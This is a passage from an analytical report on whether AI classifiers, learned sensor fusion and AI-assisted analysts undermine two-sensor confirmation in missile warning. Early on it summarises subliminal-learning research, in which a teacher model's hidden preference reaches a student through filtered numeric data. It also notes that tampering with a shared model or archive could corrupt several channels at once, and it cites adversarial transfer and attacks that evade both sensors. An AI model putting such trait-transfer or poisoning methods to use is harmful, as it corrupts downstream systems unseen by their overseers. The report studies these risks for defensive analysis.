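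Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyse what happens when several models learn from one dataset that lacks a rare type of case. If that type makes up a share p of all events, and the dataset contains n events chosen at random, then

P(the type is missing) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a type of launch accounts for an average of one in 1,000 events, an archive of 1,000 events has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example of it. The chance falls to 5 per cent with 3,000 events and to 0.1 per cent with 7,000. If the type is missing, every model trained on the archive may fail on it, even if each is highly accurate overall.

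Cohen and colleagues distinguish these failures from ones that depend on random choices during training. Retraining the model with new random choices can fix the second kind. It does little about a gap in the data, and hiring a second contractor who uses the same archive doesn't help much either.

Dividing the archive doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose two contractors each receive a different half of 2,000 recordings. The chance that both halves lack the rare launch is 0.37 × 0.37, or about 14 per cent, the same as the chance that the whole archive lacks it. Only additional recordings reduce that figure. Extra simulator runs may not help, because a rocket that the programmers never thought of will not appear in any of them.

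Like the language-model tests, the theory concerns models that receive the same inputs, so it applies less directly to sensors of different kinds.

### One pre-trained model inside several classifiers

If two contractors adapt the same foundation model, one to infrared images and the other to radar data in image form, both classifiers may keep the original model's weaknesses, such as being unable to tell two textures apart.

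Security research offers some evidence for this. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) studied image models adapted from public pre-trained models, in more than 20,000 comparisons. Inputs designed to mislead the original model often misled the adapted versions too. Knowing the original model was about as useful to an attacker as knowing every detail of how developers had adapted it. The weaknesses evidently survived adaptation, but all of these models worked with images, and a radar's output may have little in common with an infrared picture.

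Models can also acquire a flaw from training data that another model produced. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one language model, the teacher, to love cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They delete any answer containing anything but numbers and train a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than before, although its new training data never mentioned them.

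A common origin makes the effect much stronger. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared pairs of small models that shared more or less of their history:

| Teacher and student | Students whose preference rose above that of every comparison model | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting values, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
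| Different starting values, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The gap was smaller in another family of models, where the median rise was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 points when both the starting values and the training texts differed.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why a shared starting point should matter. Let d be the direction in which the teacher's internal values moved away from the original model, and e the distance they moved. If training on the teacher's data changes the student's values by u, then

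change in squared distance from the teacher = |u|² − 2e(u · d)

When u points even partly in the direction of d, a small enough change brings the student closer to the teacher. This can happen even if the training task is unrelated to the teacher's peculiarity.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a student model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when the test began with the same instruction as the training, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. Without that instruction, the student's figure was only 13 per cent. The effect also vanished when they retrained the whole model instead of a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues did find it after full retraining.

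The result about favourite animals matters here because contractors short of real data may use a foundation model to generate artificial tracks or label recordings. If two classifiers started from that same foundation model, both could acquire a bias from it that nobody would find by inspecting the data. This is an inference, since a favourite animal is very different from a missile classification and the experiments did not use infrared or radar data.

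An adversary could also affect several channels at once by tampering with a single shared model or archive. Participants in the Federation's workshop thought the risk of such tampering remained high.

### Contractors, libraries and updates

Two classifiers can have different sensors, models and training data and still depend on the same supplier. Suppose both contractors use the same software library to clean their data, and an update makes it replace missing measurements with zeros. Once both have installed the update, each classifier receives wrong values whenever its data are incomplete, so interference that interrupts both sensors could cause both classifiers to make errors at the same time. A firm that labels recordings for both contractors, or a cloud service that runs both programs, could create a similar link.

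American infrared missile warning already depends heavily on one company, SciTec. ExecutiveGov reports that SciTec won contracts for FORGE's mission data processing in 2022, for processing data from specific sensors in 2023, and for completing the system's framework in 2025. Space Systems Command valued the 2025 contract at $259 million. FORGE also uses commercial and open-source software, according to Space Daily, so some of its components are probably also used elsewhere.

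This concentration is within the infrared channel and does not by itself connect satellites to radars. The planned addition of radar data to FORGE would connect them, because faults in FORGE could then affect evidence from both. The infrared data have also become less varied now that the Space Force has retired the last two satellites of a 1970s design (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*).

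General-purpose AI models are a newer dependency. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the aim was "diversity of supply" (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026)). DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reports that, until then, Anthropic had been the only one of the Pentagon's main AI partners with models in classified work. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies already had full authorisation.

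Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers by September. He called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). This reporting does not connect the models to missile warning.

The eight suppliers provide fewer than eight independent models. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, and Nvidia has invested in Reflection. He wanted several suppliers in case one refused to cooperate or fell behind its competitors, and the policy makes sense for that purpose. It protects less well against joint errors, because models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. Tools that depend on one company's model can also all change their behaviour at about the same time for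 a reason unrelated to their accuracy, as the rapid move away from Anthropic illustrates.

### The same labels and the same tests

Someone has to label which past events were missiles before a model can learn from them. The false-track software was trained on operational logs, so its labels presumably reflect what staff and earlier software concluded at the time. If they once dismissed a real launch as a cloud, the model may learn to repeat that mistake. A trial based on the same log cannot reveal the error, because it would count the dismissal as correct. The finding that the software discarded no real events therefore depends on the labels being correct.

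Contractors who never exchange data could still train infrared and radar classifiers on the same wrong label. If an official list wrongly classified a submarine launch as a harmless test, and engineers attached that label to both the infrared and radar recordings, both classifiers would learn that launches of this kind are harmless.

Acceptance tests could also make two classifiers' errors more alike, as Knight and Leveson suspected of ordinary programs. A government might require both classifiers to pass the same 1,000 scenarios. Each contractor would correct the errors that the scenarios reveal and deliver its classifier once it passes. The remaining errors would be more likely to concern events outside the scenarios, and those events are the same for both contractors.

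### An unfamiliar rocket

A hypothetical space launch shows how much sensors that use different physics would protect a warning system if their classifiers were trained on the same simulator. Suppose a country launches a satellite on a new rocket that burns solid fuel, as many long-range missiles do, and the advance notice never reaches the duty officers. The simulator used to train both classifiers includes many missiles and some older space rockets, but nothing like this rocket.

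An infrared satellite detects the motor within a couple of minutes. Its classifier can only assign types from its training data. The short, bright burn resembles the simulated missiles more than the simulated space rockets, so the classifier reports a missile with high confidence.

The radar detects the rocket several minutes later and measures its position and speed accurately. But a rocket often takes eight minutes or more to reach orbit, and by Marsh's timings the radar could report before then. Until the last stage finishes burning, the rocket is too slow to stay in orbit, and a computer can project where it would fall to Earth. Even the final speeds are similar, at about 7.2 kilometres a second for a missile with a range of 10,000 kilometres and 7.8 for a satellite in low orbit. The radar also detects a spent stage and a discarded nose cone. In the simulator, objects like these accompany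 a warhead, so the second classifier reports a missile too.

| Question | Infrared channel | Radar channel | Are the answers still independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is something really flying? | Heat from the motor | Echo from the body | Yes |
| Where is it going? | Rough direction during the burn | Measured position and speed | Largely |
| What kind of rocket is it? | Burn compared with simulated burns | Objects and speeds compared with simulated ones | No |
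| Could it be an attack? | Depends on the type reported | Depends on the type reported | No |

Both channels correctly detect a rocket launch, and their physics makes that detection very reliable. Their agreement that the rocket is a missile is much weaker evidence, because both classifications come from the same gap in the simulator. An officer whose screen shows only "missile" twice cannot tell that the two sensors confirmed only the launch and that both classifications depend on one simulator.

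The mistake would become clear once the rocket reached orbital speed, because it would no longer have a projected point of impact. If the rocket were launched from land far away, leaders would probably have time to wait for that. If it were launched from a ship near the coast, they would have three minutes at best after the radar's report, judging by Marsh's figures for a submarine-launched missile.

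An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of the shared simulator. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 launches are unlike anything in the simulator. Each classifier mistakes 1 per cent of the familiar launches and 60 per cent of the unfamiliar ones for an attack, and the errors are otherwise independent. Both classifiers would then be wrong about 37 launches. If the radar contractor had used different data that happened to include those 100 launches, both would be wrong about fewer than two. The infrared classifier would make as many errors as before, but the radar classifier would usually be right about the same launches.

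The same gap could also hide an attack. If the simulator did not include a new missile that resembled a space rocket, both classifiers might label its launch as harmless.

### Would different signals keep the errors apart?

There are good reasons to doubt that shared tools would produce many shared errors. A foundation model might confuse a faint plume with the bright edge of a cloud, but that weakness has no obvious counterpart in radar data. Much radar software works with positions, speeds and echo strengths, for which a model pre-trained on photographs might be useless. Sunlight on a cloud also doesn't affect radar, so it wouldn't cause the same error there, whatever software the radar uses.

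Sharing a simulator could also improve safety, because two teams testing it may find more of its faults than either would alone, and each correction benefits both channels. Whether this outweighs the loss of independence depends on how much the gaps in separate simulators would overlap. In the invented example, suppose two separate simulators each lack 100 of the 10,000 launches. If they lack entirely different launches, a shared simulator could lack only about 3 to produce as few joint errors. If half of the missing launches are the same, it could lack about 52. For a secret foreign missile, separate simulators might have almost the same gaps, since both would depend on the same intelligence, and in that case keeping them separate would gain little.

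The argument from different signals is therefore more convincing for shared pre-trained models, whose flaws often concern how an input looks, than for shared intelligence estimates and labels. Estimates and labels determine what counts as a missile, and a classifier can learn the same wrong definition from heat as from radar echoes.

Engineers could settle much of this with an experiment. They would collect launches recorded by both a satellite and a radar, and keep one family of rockets out of the training data. They would build one pair of classifiers with a shared simulator and another with separate simulators, then count how often both members of each pair mislabelled the withheld rockets. With the invented rates, the first pair would be wrong together about 36 per cent of the time, and the second pair 0.6 per cent of the time if the radar's simulator covered those rockets. Twenty withheld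 launches would usually be enough to distinguish these rates. Repeating the test with a shared foundation model, and then with shared labels, would show which kind of sharing causes the most joint errors.

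## What happens to two-sensor confirmation when one model combines the sensors?

If one model combines satellite and radar data into a single verdict, officers cannot tell from that verdict whether both sensors detected an attack. Engineers build such systems because they may be more accurate than either sensor alone, but dual phenomenology depends on two separate reports. When each sensor has its own classifier, officers can at least compare the two answers, which learned fusion can prevent.

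### Three levels of fusion

*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), classifies sensor fusion by what the system combines. In early fusion, one model receives raw or lightly processed measurements from every sensor. In mid-level fusion, each sensor has its own network that reduces its data to *features*, numbers that describe patterns the network has learned to recognise, and another network combines the features. In late fusion, separate software for each sensor reaches a decision, and the system combines the decisions.

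| Level | What the system combines | What a person can learn about one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Measurements | The original data, if the system stores them, but no separate verdict |
| Mid | Learned features | Numbers that mean little to a person, unless developers add a separate verdict |
| Late | Decisions | That sensor's own verdict |

NORAD's Cold War procedure was late fusion done by people, since each site assessed its own data before NORAD compared the results. Gammelli and colleagues point out that late fusion leaves the least room to correct earlier errors. If radar software discards a faint echo as noise, nobody can later match that echo with a plume.

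Staff could try to isolate one sensor's contribution to an early-fusion model's output by blanking out the other sensor's data and running the model again. The result would be unreliable if the model had been trained only on complete data, because it might treat the missing data as a sign that there were no missiles. Developers can prevent this by hiding one sensor's data at random during training. A warning model would need such training anyway, because satellites detect a launch minutes before radars do. Staff could record the model's satellite-only output during those minutes, but once radar data arrived, the combined output would not show what the radar data alone supported.

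### The case for fusion

Fusion keeps a system working when a sensor fails. It also reduces noise and can detect a target sooner, as an invented example shows. Suppose each sensor's reading averages 0 when nothing is there and 4 during a launch, with random noise of standard deviation 1.

| Rule | False alarms per million | Launches missed |
|---|---|---|
| Both readings must exceed 3.09 | 1 | 33% |
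| The sum of the readings must exceed 6.72 | 1 | 18% |

Adding the readings almost halves the misses without increasing false alarms, because a strong reading from one sensor can make up for a weak reading from the other. It also makes fainter launches easier to detect. The chance of an alarm reaches 50% at an average reading of 3.4, compared with 3.6 under the two-sensor rule, so a rocket whose signal was growing would set off the combined alarm slightly earlier.

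Adding the readings together helps here, but it also weakens confirmation. If a fault pushes the satellite reading to 7 while the radar reads 0, the sum passes the threshold and the system raises an alarm that the two-sensor rule would have prevented. The figure of one false alarm in a million covers only ordinary, independent noise, whereas dual phenomenology is mainly meant to guard against large errors in a single sensor.

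Research on self-driving cars supports the claim that fusion improves accuracy. These cars often combine cameras with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020), detectors scored 0.361 with early fusion and 0.350 with late fusion, compared with 0.322 for a camera alone and 0.238 for LiDAR alone. Fusion also made the detectors harder to fool deliberately. In *DeepFusion* (2022), a LiDAR-only detector lost more than 10 points when researchers added noise to the laser readings, a kind of loss that a second sensor is meant to limit.

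Newer systems can lose the less important sensor with little harm. The detector in *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) scored 0.674 with both sensors and 0.645 with LiDAR alone. The best camera-only score, from a different model, was 0.35. A warning system that had lost a satellite or a radar would benefit from the same ability, but officers would need to know about the loss because an alarm would no longer have a second source.

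### Counting the same evidence twice

A report that merely repeats another is the extreme case of correlated evidence. If L is how many times likelier a report is during an attack than at other times, two independent reports give

odds of an attack afterwards = odds beforehand × L₁ × L₂

Suppose the chance of an attack is one in a million before any report, and each report is 100 times as likely if there is an attack as if there isn't. Two independent reports multiply the odds by 10,000 and raise the chance to about 1 in 100. If the second report only repeats the first, the odds rise by a factor of 100 and the chance is about 1 in 10,000. A system that counted the repeat as new evidence would overstate the chance of an attack about a hundredfold.

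Repeated evidence is easy to miss when the copies look different. For example, a satellite might detect heat, and an analyst who has seen the alert might write an intelligence report that a launch is likely. Fusion software receives both and issues its own alert, which another analyst cites in a second report. The software now has three versions of the same detection. If it treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds of an attack by a million and puts the chance at 50 per cent. The chance should still be 1 in 10,000, unless the analysts had evidence of their own.

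Deleting duplicate messages, as in the 2011 Strategic Command instruction, works when the copies are identical. But matching a satellite message to a paragraph that an analyst based on it would be much harder for software.

Gammelli and colleagues describe one remedy, in which each source sends only the evidence it has added since a shared starting point. In their example, two drones track the same target and a ground station adds up their contributions, getting exactly the result it would have calculated from the raw measurements. In a warning system, an analyst's report would then count only for what the analyst knew beyond the satellite alert, and somebody would have to record what that was.

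Learned fusion could in principle handle repeated evidence better than a fixed formula, because a model with enough examples can learn how often two inputs are wrong together. But joint errors can be too rare to provide those examples. If two channels each raise a false alarm once in 1,000 events, an archive of 100,000 events would contain an average of 0.1 joint false alarms if their errors were independent, and 1.1 if the correlation were 0.01. Even with that correlation, the archive would have a one in three chance of containing none, in which case the model could not learn from it that the errors were correlated.

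Simulated data could make this worse. If a programmer adds random noise to the simulated satellite and radar signals separately, their errors will be independent. A model trained on those signals would learn to treat agreement as near proof, no matter how correlated the real sensors' errors were.

### Covariance intersection

Engineers who track aircraft and robots have long had to combine estimates without knowing how far the errors are related. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published the standard method, *covariance intersection*, in the 1990s. For a single quantity, such as a missile's distance, it combines two estimates x₁ and x₂ like this:

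1/v = w/v₁ + (1 − w)/v₂

x = v × (w × x₁/v₁ + (1 − w) × x₂/v₂)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two errors (their average squared size), v is the variance of the combined estimate, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Engineers usually choose the w that minimizes v. If they knew the errors were independent, they would use 1/v = 1/v₁ + 1/v₂, which always gives a smaller variance.

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) illustrates the difference with two estimates that each have a variance of 1. The formula for independent errors gives a combined variance of 0.5, but if both estimates contain the same error, the true variance is still 1. Covariance intersection gives 1, so it does not treat the second estimate as an improvement.

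For a position in two or more dimensions, matrices take the place of the variances, and the method can gain something from sensors with different strengths. Take an invented case in which a satellite locates a missile well from side to side but poorly in distance, and a radar does the reverse:

| Method | Variance from side to side (km²) | Variance in distance (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite alone | 1 | 100 |
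| Radar alone | 100 | 1 |
| Both, with independent errors assumed | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Both, with covariance intersection | 1.98 | 1.98 |

Covariance intersection doubles the variance, which makes the typical error about 41 per cent larger than the formula for independent errors would give. *State Estimation* (2026) attributes this increase to the method treating the sources as totally correlated, which prevents it from using any independent information they contain. Split covariance intersection, a variant discussed in *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025), reduces the increase by separating the part of each error that is known to be independent, but it is of little help to engineers who do not know which part that is.

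The method's guarantee also requires that each estimate's variance not understate its error. If a tracker reports an error of one kilometre when its real error is ten, the combined estimate will be overconfident too. A classifier that mislabels an unfamiliar rocket with high confidence violates the same requirement.

Warning officers need a verdict as well as a position, and the same kind of weighting can be applied to evidence:

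combined L = L₁ʷ × L₂¹⁻ʷ

With two reports of strength 100, this gives a combined strength of 100 for any weight. It avoids double counting, but the second alarm then adds no confidence, even if the sensors are independent. Dual phenomenology is therefore useful only where there are good grounds to believe the sensors are independent. As with the unfamiliar rocket, the physics of infrared and radar provides good grounds for believing this when detecting a launch, but much weaker grounds when classifying it.

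### Models that neglect one sensor

A model can receive data from two sensors and make almost no use of one. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, measured this in networks with two branches, one for each input, that exchange information as they work. They cut the exchange by replacing what came from the other branch with its average over the training data, and then calculated

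utilisation rate = (accuracy with the exchange − accuracy without it) / accuracy with the exchange

In one network that recognised hand gestures from colour images and depth measurements, the utilisation rate was 0.63 for depth and 0.01 for colour. The colour branch lost most of its accuracy without depth information, while the depth branch lost very little without colour. Wu and colleagues suspect that such networks are "greedy", meaning they rely on whichever input they learn from fastest and then stop learning from the other.

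Recent studies still find that a network trained on two inputs together can learn to use one of them poorly. In *AIM* (2025), a network trained on sound and video used sound about as well as a sound-only network did, but used video much less well than a video-only network. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) used simple classifiers to measure what a network had learned from each input. On a set of recordings of people expressing emotions, the classifiers' accuracy differed by about 27 percentage points between sound and video.

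Some of this imbalance is reasonable, because ignoring an uninformative input is not a mistake. For two collections of opinion videos, the same paper attributes the gap to the text, which alone gives almost the same accuracy as all the inputs together. In missile warning, however, the second sensor is there to contradict the first on rare occasions, and training a model for average accuracy does little to preserve that ability.

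Late fusion does not necessarily solve the problem. *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation* (2023) found that inputs competed about as strongly in late fusion as in early fusion. Developers still train the branches together in such experiments, so the weaker branch can remain undeveloped. Separate training trains each branch to do the task by itself.

Ordinary tests may not reveal the neglect. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, show why with a simple linear model. Applied to warning, part of their argument becomes

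threat score = a × satellite reading + b × radar reading, where a + b = 1

When both sensors correctly give the same reading, the score is right for any choice of a and b, so a model with a at 0.95 passes every test of this kind as well as a balanced one does. But if the satellite reading is wrong by 10, the score is still wrong by 9.5 even when the radar reading is correct.

Kim and Ghosh then added noise to a camera-and-LiDAR car detector, one sensor at a time, and recorded the worse of the two results:

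| How they trained the detector | Accuracy on clean data | Accuracy with one noisy sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 76.4% | 47.4% |
| Noise in both sensors at once | 76.0% | 61.5% |
| Noise in one sensor at a time | 76.3% | 71.7% |

These scores are for the easiest cars to detect. On clean data, the detector in the last row did almost as well as the first, but on moderately difficult cars it scored 67.1 per cent, compared with 72.7 for the first. The remedy is encouraging, but it protects only against noise that developers thought to include. A model that had learned to cope with a noisy radar signal could still fail when the signal was clear and plausible but wrong.

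### When one sensor fails, and when both do

More recent detectors tolerate many faults better than the 2019 one. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six detectors and four road-mapping systems, all of which combined cameras with LiDAR, by applying 16 kinds of damage to the data at three levels of severity. On average, the detectors kept between 55 and 67 per cent of their normal score. The detector that did best on clean data was not the most robust.

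Losing camera images had little effect on the detectors, but losing many LiDAR beams had a large effect, which suggests that the detectors relied mainly on LiDAR. Missing camera views and incomplete laser echoes each did little harm alone, when the other sensor could compensate, but substantially reduced performance when they occurred together.

Newer systems show a similar pattern. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that its detector kept more than 99 per cent of its accuracy after several kinds of data loss in one sensor. It did worse in snow, scoring 1.9 points below an earlier system, because snow degrades the camera and the LiDAR at once. Such comparisons are only approximate. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) treats published scores from different tests as background because each test corrupts the data differently.

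Tests that remove both inputs at the same rate can also hide a model's dependence on one of them. *MissBench* (Pham and Le, 2026) found that emotion-recognition models could look robust when text, sound and video went missing at the same rate, but still use them very unequally when the rates differed. According to *Modality Equilibrium Matters* (2025), relying on a dominant input also makes models easier to attack.

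An opponent may be able to defeat two-sensor confirmation without damaging either sensor. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), a security study of self-driving cars, describes a single physical object that neither sensor detected. It shows that fusion can fail when one cause affects both inputs. The comparison with missile warning is loose, because a camera and a LiDAR both depend on light reflected from an object's surface.

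### Chinese research on fused verdicts

The most direct argument that fusion could undermine dual phenomenology concerns China. The United States Defense Department assesses that China has infrared satellites and large radars that could detect incoming missiles early enough for it to launch a counterstrike before they land. China therefore has the equipment to require confirmation from two kinds of sensor. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, looked for signs in Chinese military and technical writing that China requires this confirmation.

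Several studies of sensor fusion come from people connected with China's People's Liberation Army. Researchers linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang designed a system that would fuse data from several sensors to make missile detection faster and more automatic. Papers from 2017 and 2018 described AI-assisted models that take a missile's characteristics from several sensors and produce one fused result.

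Richter and Tom argue that a command centre must know which sensor a detection came from to check whether a single sensor has failed. A fused verdict can make the source hard to trace. With a nuclear strike apparently minutes away, operators might accept a verdict that the system rates as highly confident without waiting for two separate assessments to agree. Richter and Tom think fusion weakens a two-sensor rule, though they acknowledge that it does not prove China lacks one.

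The wider emphasis on speed adds to their concern. China's 2015 defence white paper gave priority to early warning and rapid response, and a 2020 military textbook hardly mentions false alarms. An earlier analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missed attacks. Chinese researchers do study false alarms, but mostly as a technical problem. One team proposed combining several radar scans before declaring a detection, and others examined what causes false alarms in infrared satellites. Some analysts hope that AI will separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time.

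There is also evidence of caution. A 2021 article in the *PLA Daily* warned against automatic nuclear retaliation, citing the false alarms of 1980 and 1983, and Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to maintain a system that retaliates automatically. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden both affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that commitment does not specify what information those humans would be shown.

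Richter and Tom name three things that would suggest separate assessment:

- Fused results have only an advisory role, so that operators also check the individual sensors.
- Separate algorithms assess each type of sensor.
- Chinese leaders discuss the risk of false alarms more openly.

They found few of these signs. In their summary, they write that China "likely lacks dual phenomenology safeguards", but they caution in their conclusion that secrecy makes a confident assessment difficult.

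The lack of published discussion is weak evidence that a government has no two-sensor rule. Journal articles reflect researchers' interests rather than the procedures a duty officer must follow, and a government that keeps its launch procedures secret would be unlikely to publish such a rule. American documents show how misleading this kind of inference can be. The Pentagon is also asking for fused threat assessments, yet the 2011 Strategic Command instruction used dual phenomenology to determine the threat level.

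The argument also applies mainly to ballistic missiles. Cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat than a large rocket, so it is hard for infrared satellites to provide a second confirmation, with or without AI. Richter and Tom find that PLA authors discuss detecting these weapons for air and missile defence, rather than as a trigger for nuclear retaliation.

### The Pentagon's Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine

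The American request came from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. Its solicitation, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (deadline 24 September 2026), is for AI software that would combine satellite imagery, radar data, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The solicitation does not describe a system for making nuclear launch decisions. Peck discusses it in the context of missile defence, where operators must allocate scarce interceptors quickly.

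The software must display new data or make them available to queries within five seconds of arrival, preferably within two. It must handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute in normal use and bursts of up to five gigabytes. Its alerts may go to an analyst for a decision, to a person who supervises, or directly into automated command-and-control processes.

Processing takes up only a few seconds of the time needed for confirmation. By Marsh's timings, a radar confirms a launch at least three and a half minutes after the satellite detects it, and no software can remove that wait. Cutting processing time from five seconds to two matters more to an interceptor crew than to a president waiting for a second sensor.

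Satellites, radars and intelligence are also the three sources in the any-two rule that Blair described. If software of this kind ever supplied nuclear warning, it could combine all three into one alert. Officers who then compared that alert with an intelligence report might not realise that the alert already included that report.

DIU asks for features that could limit this problem. The software must provide "transparent reasoning, confidence scoring, and data provenance". *Provenance* is the record of where a result came from. The supplier must also document its algorithms, models, and training and test data so that the government can evaluate them.

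How much these features would help depends on how detailed they are. Suppose an alert gives a 97 per cent chance of a missile and lists a satellite, a radar and an intelligence report as its sources. If the provenance record shows that the intelligence report drew on the same satellite detection, staff can discount the repetition, whereas with a simple list they might count three sources instead of two.

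The list also would not show what the radar data supported without the satellite. Graf describes a method for calculating how much each sensor contributes to an estimate of position or speed. These shares have an exact meaning only under certain conditions, including that the sensors' errors are independent. The calculation therefore cannot establish independence, and a sensor's share in a fused estimate is not the same as a conclusion drawn from that sensor's data alone.

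Double counting would also make the confidence score too high, and an officer who sees only the final percentage cannot correct it. The solicitation calls for confidence scores and provenance, but not for a separate result for each sensor.

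## Do analysts remain an independent check when they use AI?

Analysts who use AI can still catch its mistakes, but only if they form some judgement of their own from evidence the AI has not interpreted. In 1979 and 1980, officers exposed false warnings by checking data that the faults had not affected. An analyst today who consulted the model that classified the event, or read its output before looking at the evidence, would be more likely to repeat its mistakes. Public sources do not establish how much nuclear warning staff use such tools. Most of the evidence on whether people remain an independent check when they use AI comes from medicine, forecasting and other military work.

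### What an analyst adds

An analyst can know things that no missile sensor measures. In March 1980, staff dismissed a radar's report of a simulated missile because they knew a test was under way. An analyst might also have read a notice announcing a research rocket. People can also doubt an alarm that looks complete and correctly formatted, as the Soviet duty officer did in 1983.

The value of this check depends on how often the analyst is wrong at the same time as the software:

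P(both err) = P(software errs) × P(analyst errs, given that the software errs)

Suppose the software is wrong on 2 per cent of events and the analyst on 5 per cent. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on one event in 1,000. If the analyst accepts half of the software's mistakes, both are wrong on one in 100. The analyst's overall accuracy could be 95 per cent in either case, so it is a poor measure of how well the analyst checks the software.

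Doubting the software can also be a mistake. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment*). A useful analyst has to disagree with the software more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

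In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed in September that the report was false and that an analyst had produced it with AI (Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

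*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's reporting on an analyst at Special Operations Command who questioned a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the ship's cargo. The analyst then used AI again to help write up this result in the military's usual report format, which apparently made it look like conventional analysis.

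American forces acted on the report. Officials called off the operation after they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and discovered the chatbot's mistake. By then, aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board.

Much of this remains unconfirmed. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, two of whom described the preparations for boarding, and could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not specify where the ship was bound, and that US Central Command did not immediately respond to questions. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN either. One source's claim that the report "almost started a war" is an opinion about what a boarding might have led to.

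Intelligence counted as one of three votes in the rule that Blair described, so a report like this one could have supplied a vote that looked like a human assessment even though a chatbot had made the crucial identification. A second analyst who asked the same chatbot about the same manifest might have confirmed the mistake. The incident itself was not a missile-warning failure, and the public accounts do not describe a faulty sensor.

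The incident can be taken as evidence that the checks worked or that they almost failed. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, called this ambiguity "the catch 22 of close calls", as quoted in a Hudson Institute discussion of nuclear false alarms. Checking the original evidence stopped the operation, as in November 1979. Officials dealing with a ship probably had more time to do this than officers in a missile conference would.

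### When the software answers first

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a paper on nuclear safety reviews, distinguishes errors of omission from errors of commission. In missile warning, an officer would make an error of omission by overlooking a faint launch because the software raised no alert, and an error of commission by accepting a false alarm despite evidence against it.

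The best measurements come from medicine. In a large randomised study that Stein reviews, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations from the biased AI made little difference, and accuracy was still 9.1 points below the clinicians' unaided level. In other studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11 per cent of cases after consulting automated advice.

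On these figures, a tool can improve average accuracy and still weaken the human check. If its advice were accurate in 90 per cent of cases and biased in the rest, the clinicians' average accuracy would rise by roughly 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, but more of their remaining mistakes would coincide with the tool's.

Military operators have made similar errors. In 2003, crews of the American Patriot missile-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people, after the system classified the aircraft as threats. Stein cites an analysis that attributed the shootdowns to unwarranted trust in those classifications and training that put too little emphasis on checking them. Stated intentions also offer little protection. In flight simulators, pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert after saying beforehand that they would not.

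A more accurate tool can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If software correctly removes false missile tracks for months, operators could come to think that checking it is a waste of time.

The most encouraging evidence comes from an experiment by Kahn and colleagues. In May 2025 they gave 236 US Army cadets at West Point a target-identification task that 702 members of the public had already done. Participants identified the target themselves, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets were less prone to misjudge the advice than members of the public of similar age and education.

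Training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers answering a survey, not officers on duty. They also gave their own answer before they saw any advice, so the result does not show how they would have done if they had seen the algorithm's answer first.

### When several analysts ask the same model

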